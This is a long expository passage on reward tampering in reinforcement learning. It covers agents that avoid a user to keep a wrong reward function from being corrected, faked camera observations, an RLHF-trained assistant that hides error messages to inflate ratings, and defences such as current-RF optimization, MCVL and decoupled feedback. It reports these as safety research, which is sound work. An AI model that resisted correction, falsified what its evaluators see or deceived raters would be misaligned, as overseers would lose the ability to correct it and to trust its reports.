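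A "TI-considering" agent, where TI stands for time-inconsistency, plans for the change. It works backwards from the end of the episode:

1. For every combination of state and settings that might hold at its last decision, it finds the best action according to those settings and records it.
2. It moves back one step. For every combination at this step, it predicts where each action would lead if its later selves followed the recorded choices. It scores all the predicted states by the settings *at this step* and records the best action.
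3. It repeats the second step until it reaches the present, and then takes the action recorded for the actual state and settings.

A "TI-ignoring" agent has a simpler procedure:

1. For each possible policy, it predicts the future states as though it would follow that policy to the end.
2. It adds up the rewards that the present settings give to those states.
3. It takes the first action of the best policy. At the next step it looks up the settings again and starts over.

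The ignoring agent doesn't have to predict its future settings. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) had used the same idea to design agents that don't resist interruption.

In the gridworld, the planning agent starts with settings that reward rocks. It predicts that if it passes the user, she will correct the settings and its later selves will deliver the diamond, which is worth −1 per step by its present settings. Walking around her and delivering both rocks is worth 2, so the agent avoids her. It avoids the value cells for the same reason.

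The ignoring agent also plans to gather rocks at first. It predicts that it will keep gathering them after passing the user, so it has no reason to avoid her. She corrects the settings, and from the next step the agent plans to gather the diamond.

| Agent | What it gathers | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | everything, after changing the diamond's value | 3 | −1 |
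| Current-RF, planning for the change | both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current-RF, ignoring the change | the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The planning agent earns less of the intended reward than the standard agent that tampers. It has no incentive to make its reward function easier to satisfy, but it avoids the user to keep the wrong function from being corrected. Avoiding the user is tampering under the definition by broken conditions, so **only the version of current-RF optimization that ignores future changes prevents reward-function tampering here.** If its reward function had been right from the start, the planning agent would have protected it and gathered the diamond.

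The ignoring agent's success depends partly on the layout. The user stands next to its starting cell, and the agent has no reason to avoid her. If she stood in a distant corner, the agent would have no reason to visit her and would keep gathering rocks. It would also walk across a value cell if one lay on its shortest route. The agent is indifferent to changes in its reward function, so it neither seeks nor prevents them, and someone else has to make sure that the right ones happen.

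The choice between the two therefore depends on whether a designer is more worried about accidents and attacks or about having specified the wrong reward. Everitt and Hutter point out that a planning agent will try to keep hackers away from its reward function and will take care not to damage it when improving its own software. An ignoring agent has no incentive to improve its software, because it doesn't consider how the changes would affect its later decisions. It accepts corrections to its reward function, but these don't correct the reward functions of any agents it has built to help with its task. It also doesn't resist conversion into a planning agent, whereas a planning agent would resist the opposite conversion, so a designer who is unsure can start with the ignoring version and switch later.

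Some common learning algorithms may already belong to one type or the other. Q-learning updates its estimates as though the agent will always take the best action next, while SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may ignore future changes and that some variants of SARSA may plan for them. This doesn't make either one a current-RF agent, since both normally learn from the rewards they receive and so can still gain from tampering.

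### Three assumptions about the reward function

The planning agent protects its reward function so that its later selves will pursue the same objective. Everitt and colleagues need three assumptions to show that the agent has no other reason to influence the function.

First, the reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This condition fails if a building's owner reads the programs of cleaning robots and admits only those whose reward function penalizes scratched furniture. A robot without this penalty has a reason to add one, because getting inside would let it clean the floors, which its current reward function scores highly. The ignoring agent has the same incentive, since the change helps it get in even if it wrongly assumes that it will pursue its old objective afterwards.

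The reward function must also be uninformative about the world, so that knowing its settings doesn't help the agent predict later states. Otherwise, a planning agent could change the settings as an experiment. For example, if a robot's owner always corrects a wrong setting within a minute when she is at home, the robot could spoil a setting to find out whether she is there. An ignoring agent has no reason to do this, provided it assumes that its later selves won't see the new settings.

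Finally, when today's reward function scores a future step, the score must depend only on the physical state at that step and not on the settings in force then. The folded MDP breaks this requirement because its reward function takes the settings as part of its input. A current-RF agent that uses this function adds up the same rewards as a standard agent, so it has the same incentive to tamper. A designer using current-RF optimization therefore has to keep the settings separate from the rest of the state. This may be difficult if the reward function is supposed to represent a person who cares about what they will want in the future.

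The planning agent needs all three assumptions, while the ignoring agent needs only the first and third. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not fully hold in many settings. They recommend judging case by case how badly each one fails and what the consequences are.

### If the agent is supposed to learn its reward function

Neither version of current-RF optimization suits a reward function that users will keep improving. The planning agent resists their updates. The ignoring agent accepts them but doesn't prepare for them, so it might, for example, throw away something that a later reward function would reward it for keeping.

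An alternative is to make the learning process *uninfluenceable*. Armstrong and colleagues (2020) use this word for a process whose expected result is the same whatever the agent does. The agent can still affect how much it learns, but it can't steer the process towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

#### Learning the intended reward directly

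The first is for the agent to treat the intended settings Θ* as an unknown fact about the world and everything the user tells it as evidence. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, takes this approach. The agent needs a prior, which gives the initial probability of each possible Θ*, and a likelihood, which gives the probability that the user would provide certain data if Θ* were the intended settings. It then evaluates each policy as follows:

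1. It predicts a complete course of events, including the data the user will provide later.
2. It uses Bayes' rule to work out what it would believe about Θ* after seeing all of this.
3. It scores the predicted states by their expected intended reward under that belief.
4. It averages the scores over the possible courses of events.

The second step has to include future data. If the agent scored every plan by its current best guess about Θ*, it would be an ignoring agent and would see no benefit in asking the user questions.

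An agent can judge a plan by what it will believe later without making the hedonistic agent's mistake. A LessWrong post, *value learners and wireheading*, explains how, using the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich. The drone should evaluate its actions by the utility function it will have afterwards, but that function changes through an abstract calculation, not a physical event. The drone's probability distribution determines which actions and observations count as evidence, and rewriting a file in its memory is not evidence about what anyone wants.

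In the grid with the expert and the fool, for example, the fool always reports +1 for both kinds of item. A learner that knows which of the two is reliable expects an intended reward of 1.5 per step after visiting the expert. Visiting the fool would teach it nothing, so every item would still have an expected value of 0. The learner therefore visits the expert, unlike an agent that maximizes observed reward.

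This result depends entirely on the likelihood. If the designer writes one that treats both people as reliable, the agent expects 1.5 from visiting either of them, so it goes to whoever is closer. It has no incentive to seek out bad data, but it can't recognize bad data either. If the fool is closer, the agent therefore gathers everything, for an average intended reward of 0.

The agent can't learn the likelihood from experience, because it would have to compare what users say with what they intend, and it never observes Θ* or the intended rewards. The designer therefore has to specify how the data relate to the intention. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest assuming that users are roughly rational, so that they are more likely to choose actions that better serve the intended task. But this assumption doesn't describe data from a user the agent has misled, or data the agent has entered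 itself. A wrong likelihood can also make the agent dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

In the causal diagram, the user's data can affect the intended rewards only through the agent's later actions. This requires that the data are private to the agent and that the rewards don't depend directly on them. If the data also reveal nothing about how states will develop, the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative about Θ*. The designer usually wants this, but an agent could also get more information by forcefully interrogating the user.

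All of this treats Θ* as fixed. If people's wants can change, an agent that aims to satisfy them could have an incentive to change them, like the assistant that gets its user hooked on games. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a drug that makes people care only about having more of the drug.

#### Asking what a safe policy would have led to

The second approach uses a fixed policy, π_safe, which the designer has chosen because it has little influence on the user. The agent scores its plans by the reward function that *would* have resulted if it had followed π_safe from the start. One way to calculate this is by repeated sampling:

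1. The agent samples a course of events that might follow from the plan.
2. It samples intended settings that fit those events.
3. It simulates the episode again from the beginning under π_safe, to see which settings Θ̃ the user would have produced.
4. It scores the states from the first step by the settings from the third, and averages over many samples.

In the gridworld, π_safe could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how she updates the settings can work out that she would have set them to reward diamonds, so it gathers the diamond. Tampering with the real value cells doesn't help, because the score doesn't depend on them. As in direct learning, the only remaining reason to influence the real reward function is to make it more informative, here about what the function would have been under π_safe.

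The advantage is that the agent may be able to learn how users update a reward function by watching them do it, so the designer doesn't have to specify the likelihood by hand. This works only if the updates have stable causes that are the same in the actual and hypothetical worlds. The sampling procedure above still needs a prior over the intended settings. Someone also has to choose π_safe, and the agent may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under that policy. For example, if a robot would never enter the kitchen under π_safe, it may ignore its owner's correction for scratching the kitchen floor.

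Both approaches can require a lot of computation, because the agent has to simulate its own future learning for each plan. But an agent that is uncertain about later updates can prepare for several possible reward functions, which may make it more careful about side effects.

Everitt and colleagues also suggest a combination in which the agent learns its reward function by one of these methods but ignores possible changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function. The agent has no incentive to prevent this, and after the replacement it behaves like an ordinary TI-ignoring agent.

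### What the method needs in practice

A current-RF agent has to predict future states and evaluate them with its current reward function. Agents that plan with an explicit model of their environment already predict future states, and in their 2019 post Everitt and colleagues expected that designers could convert most of these agents fairly easily. Model-free agents are harder to convert because they learn directly from experience how much reward each action tends to bring. Their estimates therefore mix predictions about the world with the reward function used during training.

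The 2019 gridworld experiment used a model-free agent anyway. Everitt and colleagues trained one estimate of how many rocks would end up in the goal area and another for diamonds. The current reward word determined which estimate the agent maximized. The agent started by pursuing diamonds, as the designer intended, and didn't push the reward word, though it would have switched to rocks if it had pushed it by accident. This works because the possible rewards in that grid depend on two quantities, which the designer knew in advance. Tasks like being a helpful assistant have no such short list of quantities.

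Query access is also difficult if a person provides the rewards. An agent can run a reward program on a hypothetical state, but it can't ask a person to rate every future it considers. It needs a model trained to predict the person's ratings, and the model's errors become part of the reward function.

Current-RF optimization doesn't improve a bad reward function. The boat that circles in a lagoon would keep circling, because its current reward function gives circling a high score. Unlike a planning agent, an ignoring agent at least lets the designer fix the reward function.

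### A test in deep reinforcement learning

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) developed modification-considering value learning (MCVL) to apply the idea to ordinary deep reinforcement learning. They write that earlier work had not evaluated the idea in practice, although the small 2019 experiment was a first step.

The agents they modify learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experiences that each consist of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. MCVL treats every new experience as a possible modification of the agent and decides whether to let it into the buffer:

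1. The agent compares the reward it received with the prediction of a learned reward model. If the two are close, it stores the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
3. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting states. It scores them with its *present* reward model, and uses its present value estimates for whatever happens after the end of the run.
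4. It stores the experience if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

The current reward model serves as Θₖ, and the agent uses the two copies to see how learning from the experience would change its behaviour. In this respect MCVL resembles the planning agent.

Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee for the case where each score is within ε of the policy's true intended return, meaning its total intended reward with later rewards discounted. The agent accepts an experience only if the first score is at least as high as the second, and the two errors together can change the difference between the scores by at most 2ε. The agent therefore rejects any experience that would lower the intended return by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. In general, nothing ensures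 that ε is small.

The reward model needs initial data to learn what the task is. In four gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected these data in a safe version of the environment with the means of cheating removed. In three simulated robot tasks, they used data from random behaviour, which was unlikely to trigger the cheat. In one of these tasks, for example, a robot arm received a one-off bonus of 50 for keeping its tip in a small region for 15 frames in a row.

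Each agent had ten training runs per task. The ordinary agents learned to cheat, while MCVL earned about as much of the intended reward as an agent trained directly on it. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, where a switch raises the observed reward for rocks to +10, MCVL rejected the experiences that would have taught it to collect rocks. In the robot tasks, it did much better than an agent that stopped learning after the initial data, so it hadn't avoided cheating just by ceasing to learn.

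Some of the most informative results come from versions with a part changed or removed:

- **No checks, but a frozen reward model.** Here the agent simply kept learning from the rewards predicted by its initial model. This did as well as training on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks, so much of the benefit may come from the fixed reward model. But in one gridworld the agent learned to cheat, and in one run of a robot task it drove its predicted return far above anything achievable while its real performance collapsed.
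- **Discarding every surprising reward.** The agent avoided the cheat but never reached the best performance, because some surprising rewards were legitimate.
- **Checking after a single training step.** This did not reliably prevent cheating. One step hardly changes the policy, and by the time the policy does change, the agent's own estimates already favour the cheat.
- **Less initial training.** With none, MCVL cheated as much as the ordinary agent. In the gridworld where they varied the amount, 300 steps were enough in every run.

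Opryshko and colleagues also considered a common alternative, which penalizes an agent for departing from a policy known to be safe. They calculated whether any size of penalty would make the desired policy score higher than both the cheating policy and the safe one. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, no penalty did so in any run, because a penalty large enough to rule out cheating also ruled out the desired improvement over the safe policy.

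On the robot tasks, MCVL made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. The checks also used the true environment to predict what each copy would do, except in one test in a simple gridworld. That test used a learned model and also succeeded. A designer can't simulate a real household exactly to see what a robot would do, so learned models would have to work in much more complicated environments.

None of the seven tasks includes a user who corrects a reward function that was wrong from the start. An agent that evaluates new experiences with its old reward model could reject the correction, just as the planning agent avoids the user. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poor initial model can entrench bad preferences. MCVL also wouldn't stop the boat from circling if its reward model had learned to give reward for the targets.

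In Tomato Watering, where a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato, MCVL succeeded only because Opryshko and colleagues gave it a model that tracked the real tomatoes. Without such a model, the agent would have scored its plans by what it expected to see, and its unchanged reward function would have given the maximum reward to the view from inside the bucket.

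## Removing the incentive to falsify what the reward function sees

Current-RF optimization doesn't remove the incentive to falsify observations, because an unchanged reward function scores a false observation of a good outcome as highly as a true one.

In the 2021 version of the fake-diamond grid, the agent and the reward function share a view of only four cells. The agent observes a reward of 1 per step if it delivers the one real diamond, and 4 per step if it fills its view with fakes from the special cell and then goes to the goal area.

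The designer can prevent this by giving the reward function something other than the latest picture.

### Rewards based on the whole history

The picture with four fakes looks the same as one with four real diamonds, but the agent's history also includes its visits to the special cell. Everitt and colleagues show that the history is enough in principle. **If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, then there is a reward function of the full history that gives an agent no reason to do anything else.** We can construct it as follows:

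1. Call the policy π. Because π is deterministic, it prescribes exactly one action after each possible history.
2. Let the reward at each step be 1 if every action so far is the one π prescribes, and 0 otherwise.
3. An agent that follows π gets 1 at every step, which is the most it can get.
4. An agent that departs from π gets 0 from then on, whatever its camera shows. Any chance of departing while there are rewards left to collect lowers its expected total.
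5. An optimal agent therefore acts as π does for as long as its actions matter, and so does the task.

In the grid, this function gives a reward only if the agent takes one step up, steps to the right and then stops. If the agent visits the special cell, it never gets a reward again. The policy has to be deterministic because a random one allows many different histories, so a single history wouldn't show whether the agent had followed it.

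The result has little practical use because a designer who could write this reward function would already have π and could install it directly. A useful reward function identifies when the task is complete and leaves the agent to work out how to complete it. A designer could compromise by withholding reward after certain actions, such as a visit to the special cell, but would have to know every action that falsifies the observations.

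The policy π also has to exist, which in an unknown or random environment usually requires observations that reveal something about the task. A history-based reward function can't prevent its own replacement, because it can no longer withhold reward once the agent has replaced it.

### Rewards based on beliefs

A reward function could instead take the agent's beliefs as its input. Hibbard proposed this in 2012, starting from how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see them, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness by his mental model of them rather than by what he sees. Watching a film on television changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

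His "model-based utility functions" work in two steps:

1. From its history h of actions and observations, the agent infers a model q of its environment. It chooses the model with the highest P(h | q) × ρ(q), where P(h | q) measures how well the model explains the history and ρ(q) is a prior that favours short models.
2. It computes utility from the hidden states in that model. If z is a possible course of hidden states, then

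u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u(h, z).

Observations now matter only as evidence about z. Everitt and colleagues write the reward as R(Bₜ; Θ), where Bₜ is the agent's belief state and Θ stands for the settings of the reward function. The belief state could be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. In the grid, it includes an estimate of how many real diamonds are in the goal area:

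| Situation | Diamonds in view | Estimated real diamonds | Reward from the view | Reward from the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real diamond delivered, clear lens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing delivered, four fakes | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Real diamond delivered, then four fakes | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The agent knows that it visited the special cell four times, so it doesn't mistake the fakes for diamonds and gains nothing from them. But in the last row the fakes don't make it worse off either, because nothing in this grid moves a delivered diamond. The agent can cover its lens and remain sure that the diamond is there.

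Hibbard's main example gives the agent a positive reason to leave its observations unaltered. The environment has three hidden true-or-false variables, s, r and v. The agent can observe s and v, or use a delusion box to replace both observations with values of its choice. Its utility is 1 when it guesses r correctly and 0 otherwise. The variables follow a fixed pattern, except that s has a 1% chance of taking the wrong value at each step.

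The value of r is always the previous value of s, so an agent with a clear view can guess correctly every time. If it uses the box, it has to extrapolate from the last values it saw. Its guesses are 99% accurate at first, but each unseen error in s also affects later values. Its accuracy falls to about 72% after about 70 steps without looking and eventually approaches 50%. The agent's model predicts this loss, so the agent doesn't use the box.

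Hibbard points out that this reason disappears in a deterministic environment, because once the agent has an accurate model, it can predict everything without observing it. He demonstrates the method with examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

Another difficulty is that the designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests writing a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and adding pictures and descriptions to help the agent find John Smith in whatever model it learns. During a training period, the agent only learns about its environment, and then it switches to the utility function. If nothing in the model matches the specification, the agent fails or has to keep looking. In the example above, the specification is "the variable that the agent doesn't observe", which works because there is exactly one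 such variable.

### If the predictive model changes

A belief-based reward depends on the predictive model that turns observations into beliefs, so this model is a new weak point. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the diamond is inside the goal area rather than outside it. One predictive model might represent this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that returns the first number would give 0.9 under the first model and 0.1 under the second, although the belief is the same. After a switch to the second model, the agent would get more reward by moving the diamond out of the goal area.

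The agent could cause such a switch by tampering, but ordinary further training could also do it. As with a changing reward function, the agent's response depends on how it plans:

- **An agent that plans for the change may protect its predictive model**, because a later self with a different encoding might undo its work. It could also accept the new model and alter the reward function to match, for example by making it pay the second number. Everitt and colleagues derive this for a fixed reward function and a model that affects the world only through the agent's actions.
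- **An agent that ignores the change has no incentive to influence the model**, under the same two conditions. It judges all future beliefs by its present model, and the designer also has to make it assume that its later selves won't treat the new model as information about the world.

The first agent may resist training that would make its beliefs more accurate. The second allows this training, but the designer then has to check that the reward function still fits the new encoding.

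### What the reward function has to read

Even with a stable predictive model, the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent can earn reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets, which is a form of gaming.

The beliefs must also contain the relevant information. A predictive model trained only to forecast observations need not track anything that will never affect them. In the 2021 grid, the agent's view clears if it tries to add a fifth fake, so predicting what it would then see requires knowing where the real diamonds are. If the fakes were permanent and covered the whole view, the model could predict just as well without tracking the real diamonds. Observations only need to reveal progress at some point, because the designer can withhold reward until the agent's history makes it clear that the task is done, which gives the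 agent an incentive to check.

One might try to check a reading of an agent's beliefs by training the agent to report them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to show why this can fail. It calls an answer honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. In one example, an engineer trains an agent to judge whether code is correct. "Say whether it is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" produce the same answers on code the engineer can assess, but different answers on code with bugs the engineer would miss.

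Friedl and colleagues prove two results about such agents. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that predicts the verdict, unless the method has a way to choose between agents that perform equally well.

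A reward function that learns to read belief states faces a similar ambiguity. When the lens is clear, "a diamond is in the goal area" and "a person looking through this camera would see a diamond there" are true in the same cases. They differ when the camera's view is faked, and by then the function may have learned the wrong one. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that use the agent's internals as well as its behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability research as a source of such feedback.

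### Combining beliefs with current-RF optimization

Belief-based rewards deal with false inputs and current-RF optimization with changes to the reward function, so a designer can use both. In the version that ignores future changes, the agent at time t evaluates each policy by

E[Σᵢ R(Bᵢ; Θₜ)],

where the beliefs Bᵢ come from its *present* predictive model and Θₜ are the *present* settings of the reward function. It plans in the same way as the TI-ignoring agent, except that it predicts and scores its own beliefs instead of the states themselves.

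Suppose a grid contains both the value cells and the cell that adds fake diamonds, and the settings are correct at the start. Stepping on the rocks' value cell changes only later settings, which don't appear in the sum. Adding fakes changes only later views, and the agent's predicted beliefs still contain one real diamond.

The agent has to score its beliefs, and it has to use its present settings to do so. If it scored its beliefs by future settings, it would have an incentive to change those settings so that rocks count as valuable. If it scored pictures by its present settings, it would have an incentive to fake the pictures.

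Hibbard later proposed a similar combination for agents that learn their utility function from people. Such an agent could raise its utility by changing the people, so he proposed that it evaluate the outcome at one time from the perspective of humans at a different time. Changing what people want then doesn't change the score.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that under their assumptions, the combined agent has no incentive for either kind of reward tampering. They give pseudocode but no experiment. The design still requires a good reward function, and one that takes belief states as input may be harder to write than one that takes pictures, especially if the beliefs are the activations of a neural network.

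### Using reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* introduced value reinforcement learning, in which the designer doesn't have to specify exactly what each state is worth. The agent receives rewards as usual but treats them as evidence about an unknown utility function u, and it tries to maximize u.

In the paper's model, the agent takes one action, reaches a state s and receives one reward r. It has two kinds of belief about that reward:

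- B(r | s) is the probability that its sensor will report r in state s.
- C(r | s) is the probability that a working sensor would report r. The agent calculates this from C(u), its prior over utility functions, by adding up the probabilities of all those with u(s) = r.

An agent that updates its beliefs about u and maximizes the result can still have an incentive to falsify its reward. Suppose a chess agent considers two utility functions. Both give 0 to a neutral position, but the first gives −1 to a loss and the second gives +1. The agent correctly considers the first more likely, with a probability of 2/3. It can lose on purpose and fix its sensor at 1. A reward of 1 in a lost position would rule out the first function, so the agent expects to become certain that losing is good. It therefore values this plan at 1 and chooses it over a neutral position, which it values at 0.

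In general, after the agent sees reward r in state s, only utility functions with u(s) = r remain possible, so the expected utility of the state is always r and the agent acts as an ordinary reward-maximizer.

The paper's solution is to allow only actions for which B(r | s) = C(r | s), for every reward and every state that might result. The agent must expect its sensor to report what a working one would. Fixing the sensor at 1 in a lost position fails this test, because B gives the reward 1 a probability of 1 while C gives it 1/3. For permitted actions, the agent's expected belief about u after the reward equals its belief before:

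Σᵣ B(r | s) C(u | s, r) = Σᵣ C(r | s) × C(u) C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = C(u).

The value of an action therefore reduces to

Σₛ,ᵤ B(s | a) C(u) u(s),

which no longer contains the reward. Losing with a working sensor is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the reward it actually receives. The paper compares this to looking for milk in a fridge: the decision to look shouldn't change your belief about the milk, but what you see should.

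The designer has to make B and C agree wherever the sensor works, but doesn't have to list the actions that falsify the reward. The paper suggests working out C from the agent's predictions in a few states where the sensor is known to be reliable. In its experiment, with seven possible rewards and ten utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough. Under most settings of the experiment, the agent was permitted only actions that left the sensor unchanged.

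The test doesn't catch every falsification. A sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in the neutral position, where both utility functions give 0. The agent gains nothing by breaking its sensor this way but might do so by accident. A worse case is a utility function that values whatever number the sensor displays. No reading can be evidence against it, so the designer has to exclude it or give it a very low prior probability. The theorem also covers only a single action, and the paper leaves longer sequences open.

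### When a Bayesian agent still fails

An agent can treat reward purely as evidence and still perform almost as badly as possible. Everitt and colleagues proved this in 2017 for corrupt reward MDPs, where the observed reward may differ from the intended one. Their agent starts with a prior over possible environments, updates it correctly, and maximizes the expected *intended* reward.

Further assumptions make the task easier. The agent can reach every state and stay there, only a limited number of states have false rewards, and states with high intended rewards are common. Even so, in some sets of environments the agent's worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states whose rewards might be false.

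For example, suppose a robot can move freely between ten rooms, and up to two of them may report false rewards:

1. The robot visits every room and observes rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
2. Given its prior, one room now has the highest expected intended reward. Suppose it is the room that reports 1. The robot goes there and stays.
3. In one possible environment, that room is really worth 0.1, and the room that reports 0.1 is really worth 1. The other eight reports are correct.
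4. The robot observes the same rewards in this environment, so it makes the same choice. It gets 0.1 per step when it could have had 1, for a regret of 0.9.

A more suspicious prior doesn't solve the problem. A robot that distrusts very high rewards may settle in the room that reports 0.7, but in another possible environment that room is worth 0.1. Going back to check doesn't help, because the robot learns about each room's reward only while it is in that room. The argument works only if the prior makes one room strictly better than the rest, but nearly all priors do.

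The two theorems don't contradict each other. Value reinforcement learning assumes that the sensor works unless the agent deliberately interferes with it, and that the agent can predict what an altered sensor will report. In the ten rooms, the false rewards are there before the robot arrives, and it has no way to know which ones they are.

In the house robot example, the shower short-circuits the reward sensor, which then reports 1 whatever the intended reward. If the robot knows this in advance, B and C differ and the constraint keeps it out of the shower. If it doesn't know, it takes the 1 as evidence that its owner wants it to stand in the shower, and it learns the wrong goal even though it had no incentive to falsify anything.

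The 2017 result is also about the worst environment in a set. The robot does well on average if the swapped rooms are as unlikely as its prior implies, but a designer who relies on this has to trust the prior.

### When people see only part of what happened

Many AI systems learn their reward function from people who compare examples of the system's behaviour, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when these people see only part of the behaviour. A person forms a belief about what happened and prefers the example that seems better according to that belief. Standard RLHF doesn't account for this, so it learns to reward whatever *looks* good to the person. The reward depends on beliefs, as in Hibbard's proposal, but on the evaluator's beliefs rather than the agent's, and the evaluator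 may not know that there is tape on the lens even though the agent does.

In one example, an assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. The assistant can attempt a difficult installation, skip it, or attempt it with error messages switched off. If the installation doesn't appear in the log, the user may suspect a hidden failure or assume that the assistant never tried. When the user is not suspicious enough, hiding the errors gets the best ratings. In a small experiment, the trained agent switched between hiding errors and leaving them visible at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

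Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, put the core of the argument into one inequality. Let J be a policy's true value, J_obs how good it looks to the evaluator, and Δ = J_obs − J the evaluator's error. A policy that looks best must look at least as good as the truly best policy, so

Δ(looks best) − Δ(truly best) ≥ J(truly best) − J(looks best).

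For example, suppose the best policy has a true value of 10, but the evaluator scores it 8. A policy with a true value of 6 must score at least 8 to match or beat it. The evaluator's error must therefore rise from −2 to at least +2, which offsets the loss of 4 in true value.

The error can rise in two ways. The agent can make the evaluator overestimate its performance more, which Lang and colleagues call "deceptive inflation". It can also make the evaluator underestimate its performance less, but perform worse as a result, which they call "overjustification". An assistant does this if, to prove that an installation succeeded, it fills the log with details the user doesn't want. If what happened fully determines the observations, a policy that looks best but isn't must do at least one of the two, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

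A designer could try to correct for the evaluator's limited view by modelling what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small cases where standard RLHF had failed. It found the best policy in three, though one of those successes was luck according to their theory. But some information is missing from the feedback. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant switched off the error messages, the user's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases. A reward function can then fit all the feedback while giving an extremely high value to the case where the messages were switched off.

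The evaluator's error disappears if the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for an assistant and a human who share a reward function that only the human knows at first. If the human knows the assistant's policy, her beliefs remain calibrated even when the assistant blocks her view. She is less certain, but events she considers 70% likely still happen 70% of the time.

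They also show that removing the incentive to inflate reward doesn't remove every reason to interfere with observations. In their definition, an action interferes if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the reward but given the human more information. An assistant that fully shares the human's goals may still do this for three reasons:

- It may use what it blocks as a signal, to tell the human something that only it knows. Individual actions then hide information, but there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere.
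- It may hide information so that the human's choice reveals what she wants. This reason disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences directly, or if she plays optimally.
- It may simplify a decision for someone who makes more mistakes when she has all the facts.

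## Collecting feedback that the agent's actions cannot corrupt

The robot in the ten rooms settled in a bad room because it observed each room's reward only while it was there. Ordinary reinforcement learning works this way, so nothing the agent observes elsewhere can contradict a false reward. Decoupled feedback removes the problem by giving the agent feedback about a state or action other than its current one.

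### Learning about one state from another

Everitt and colleagues proposed the idea in 2017 as an extension of their corrupt reward MDP. An ordinary agent in state s observes only R̂(s). A decoupled agent observes a pair,

(s′, R̂ₛ(s′)),

where s′ is a randomly chosen state and R̂ₛ(s′) is a report of its reward. The subscript shows that the report can depend on where the agent is when it receives it. The report is blank if the agent can't learn about s′ from s. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every report is blank unless s′ is the current state.

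The main assumptions are that a corrupt state can falsify any feedback the agent receives while in that state, but none that it receives elsewhere, and that at most q states are corrupt. These assumptions suit a faulty sensor, such as one that short-circuits when a house robot is in the shower. The robot receives false feedback there, but when it is in the kitchen, someone can still tell it what showering is worth.

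Suppose there are two states, rewards are 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The intended rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0 if the second state is corrupt, or 1 and 1 if the first is. In both states, a decoupled agent receives reports that the first state's reward is 0 and the second's is 1. If either report were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt, so the agent can be sure of both rewards.

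Everitt and colleagues prove a general version. An agent that can reach every state can learn all the intended rewards in a finite expected time if at least one of these conditions holds for each state s′:

- The agent can hear about s′ in a state it knows to be safe.
- The agent can hear about s′ in more than 2q different states.

Under the first condition, the agent trusts the report from the safe state. Under the second, it takes a majority vote. At most q of the reports are false, so at least q + 1 are true, and the true ones all agree.

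Up to two of the ten rooms may give false reports, so the robot needs reports about each room from at least five rooms. Suppose it can hear about every room wherever it is. One room reports a reward of 1 for itself but is really worth 0.1, and the eight rooms with accurate reports now give the true value, so the robot goes instead to the room that is really worth 1. The proof guarantees only that the robot will have heard everything within an expected 400,000 steps. This bound is very loose, since a robot that chose rooms at random would need about 520 steps on average.

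After learning the rewards, the agent faces an ordinary MDP, and its average regret per step can go to zero. This is true even of the Bayesian agent whose regret could approach 1 − 1/n without decoupled feedback.

How easily a designer can meet the conditions depends on the kind of feedback:

| Feedback | States the agent can learn about | Are the conditions realistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | only the current one | only if no state is corrupt |
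| Watching a person act | those the person could soon reach | sometimes |
| Stories about what people value | any that someone can describe | yes |
| Occasional careful evaluations by a person | any, including from a safe laboratory | yes |

Watching a person act is a borderline case. Suppose a person keeps trying to leave a certain state, but the agent's faulty sensors there show her choosing to stay. If no other state provides evidence about which state she prefers, the agent will wrongly conclude that she likes this one and keep her in it, even though it has no incentive to corrupt its evidence.

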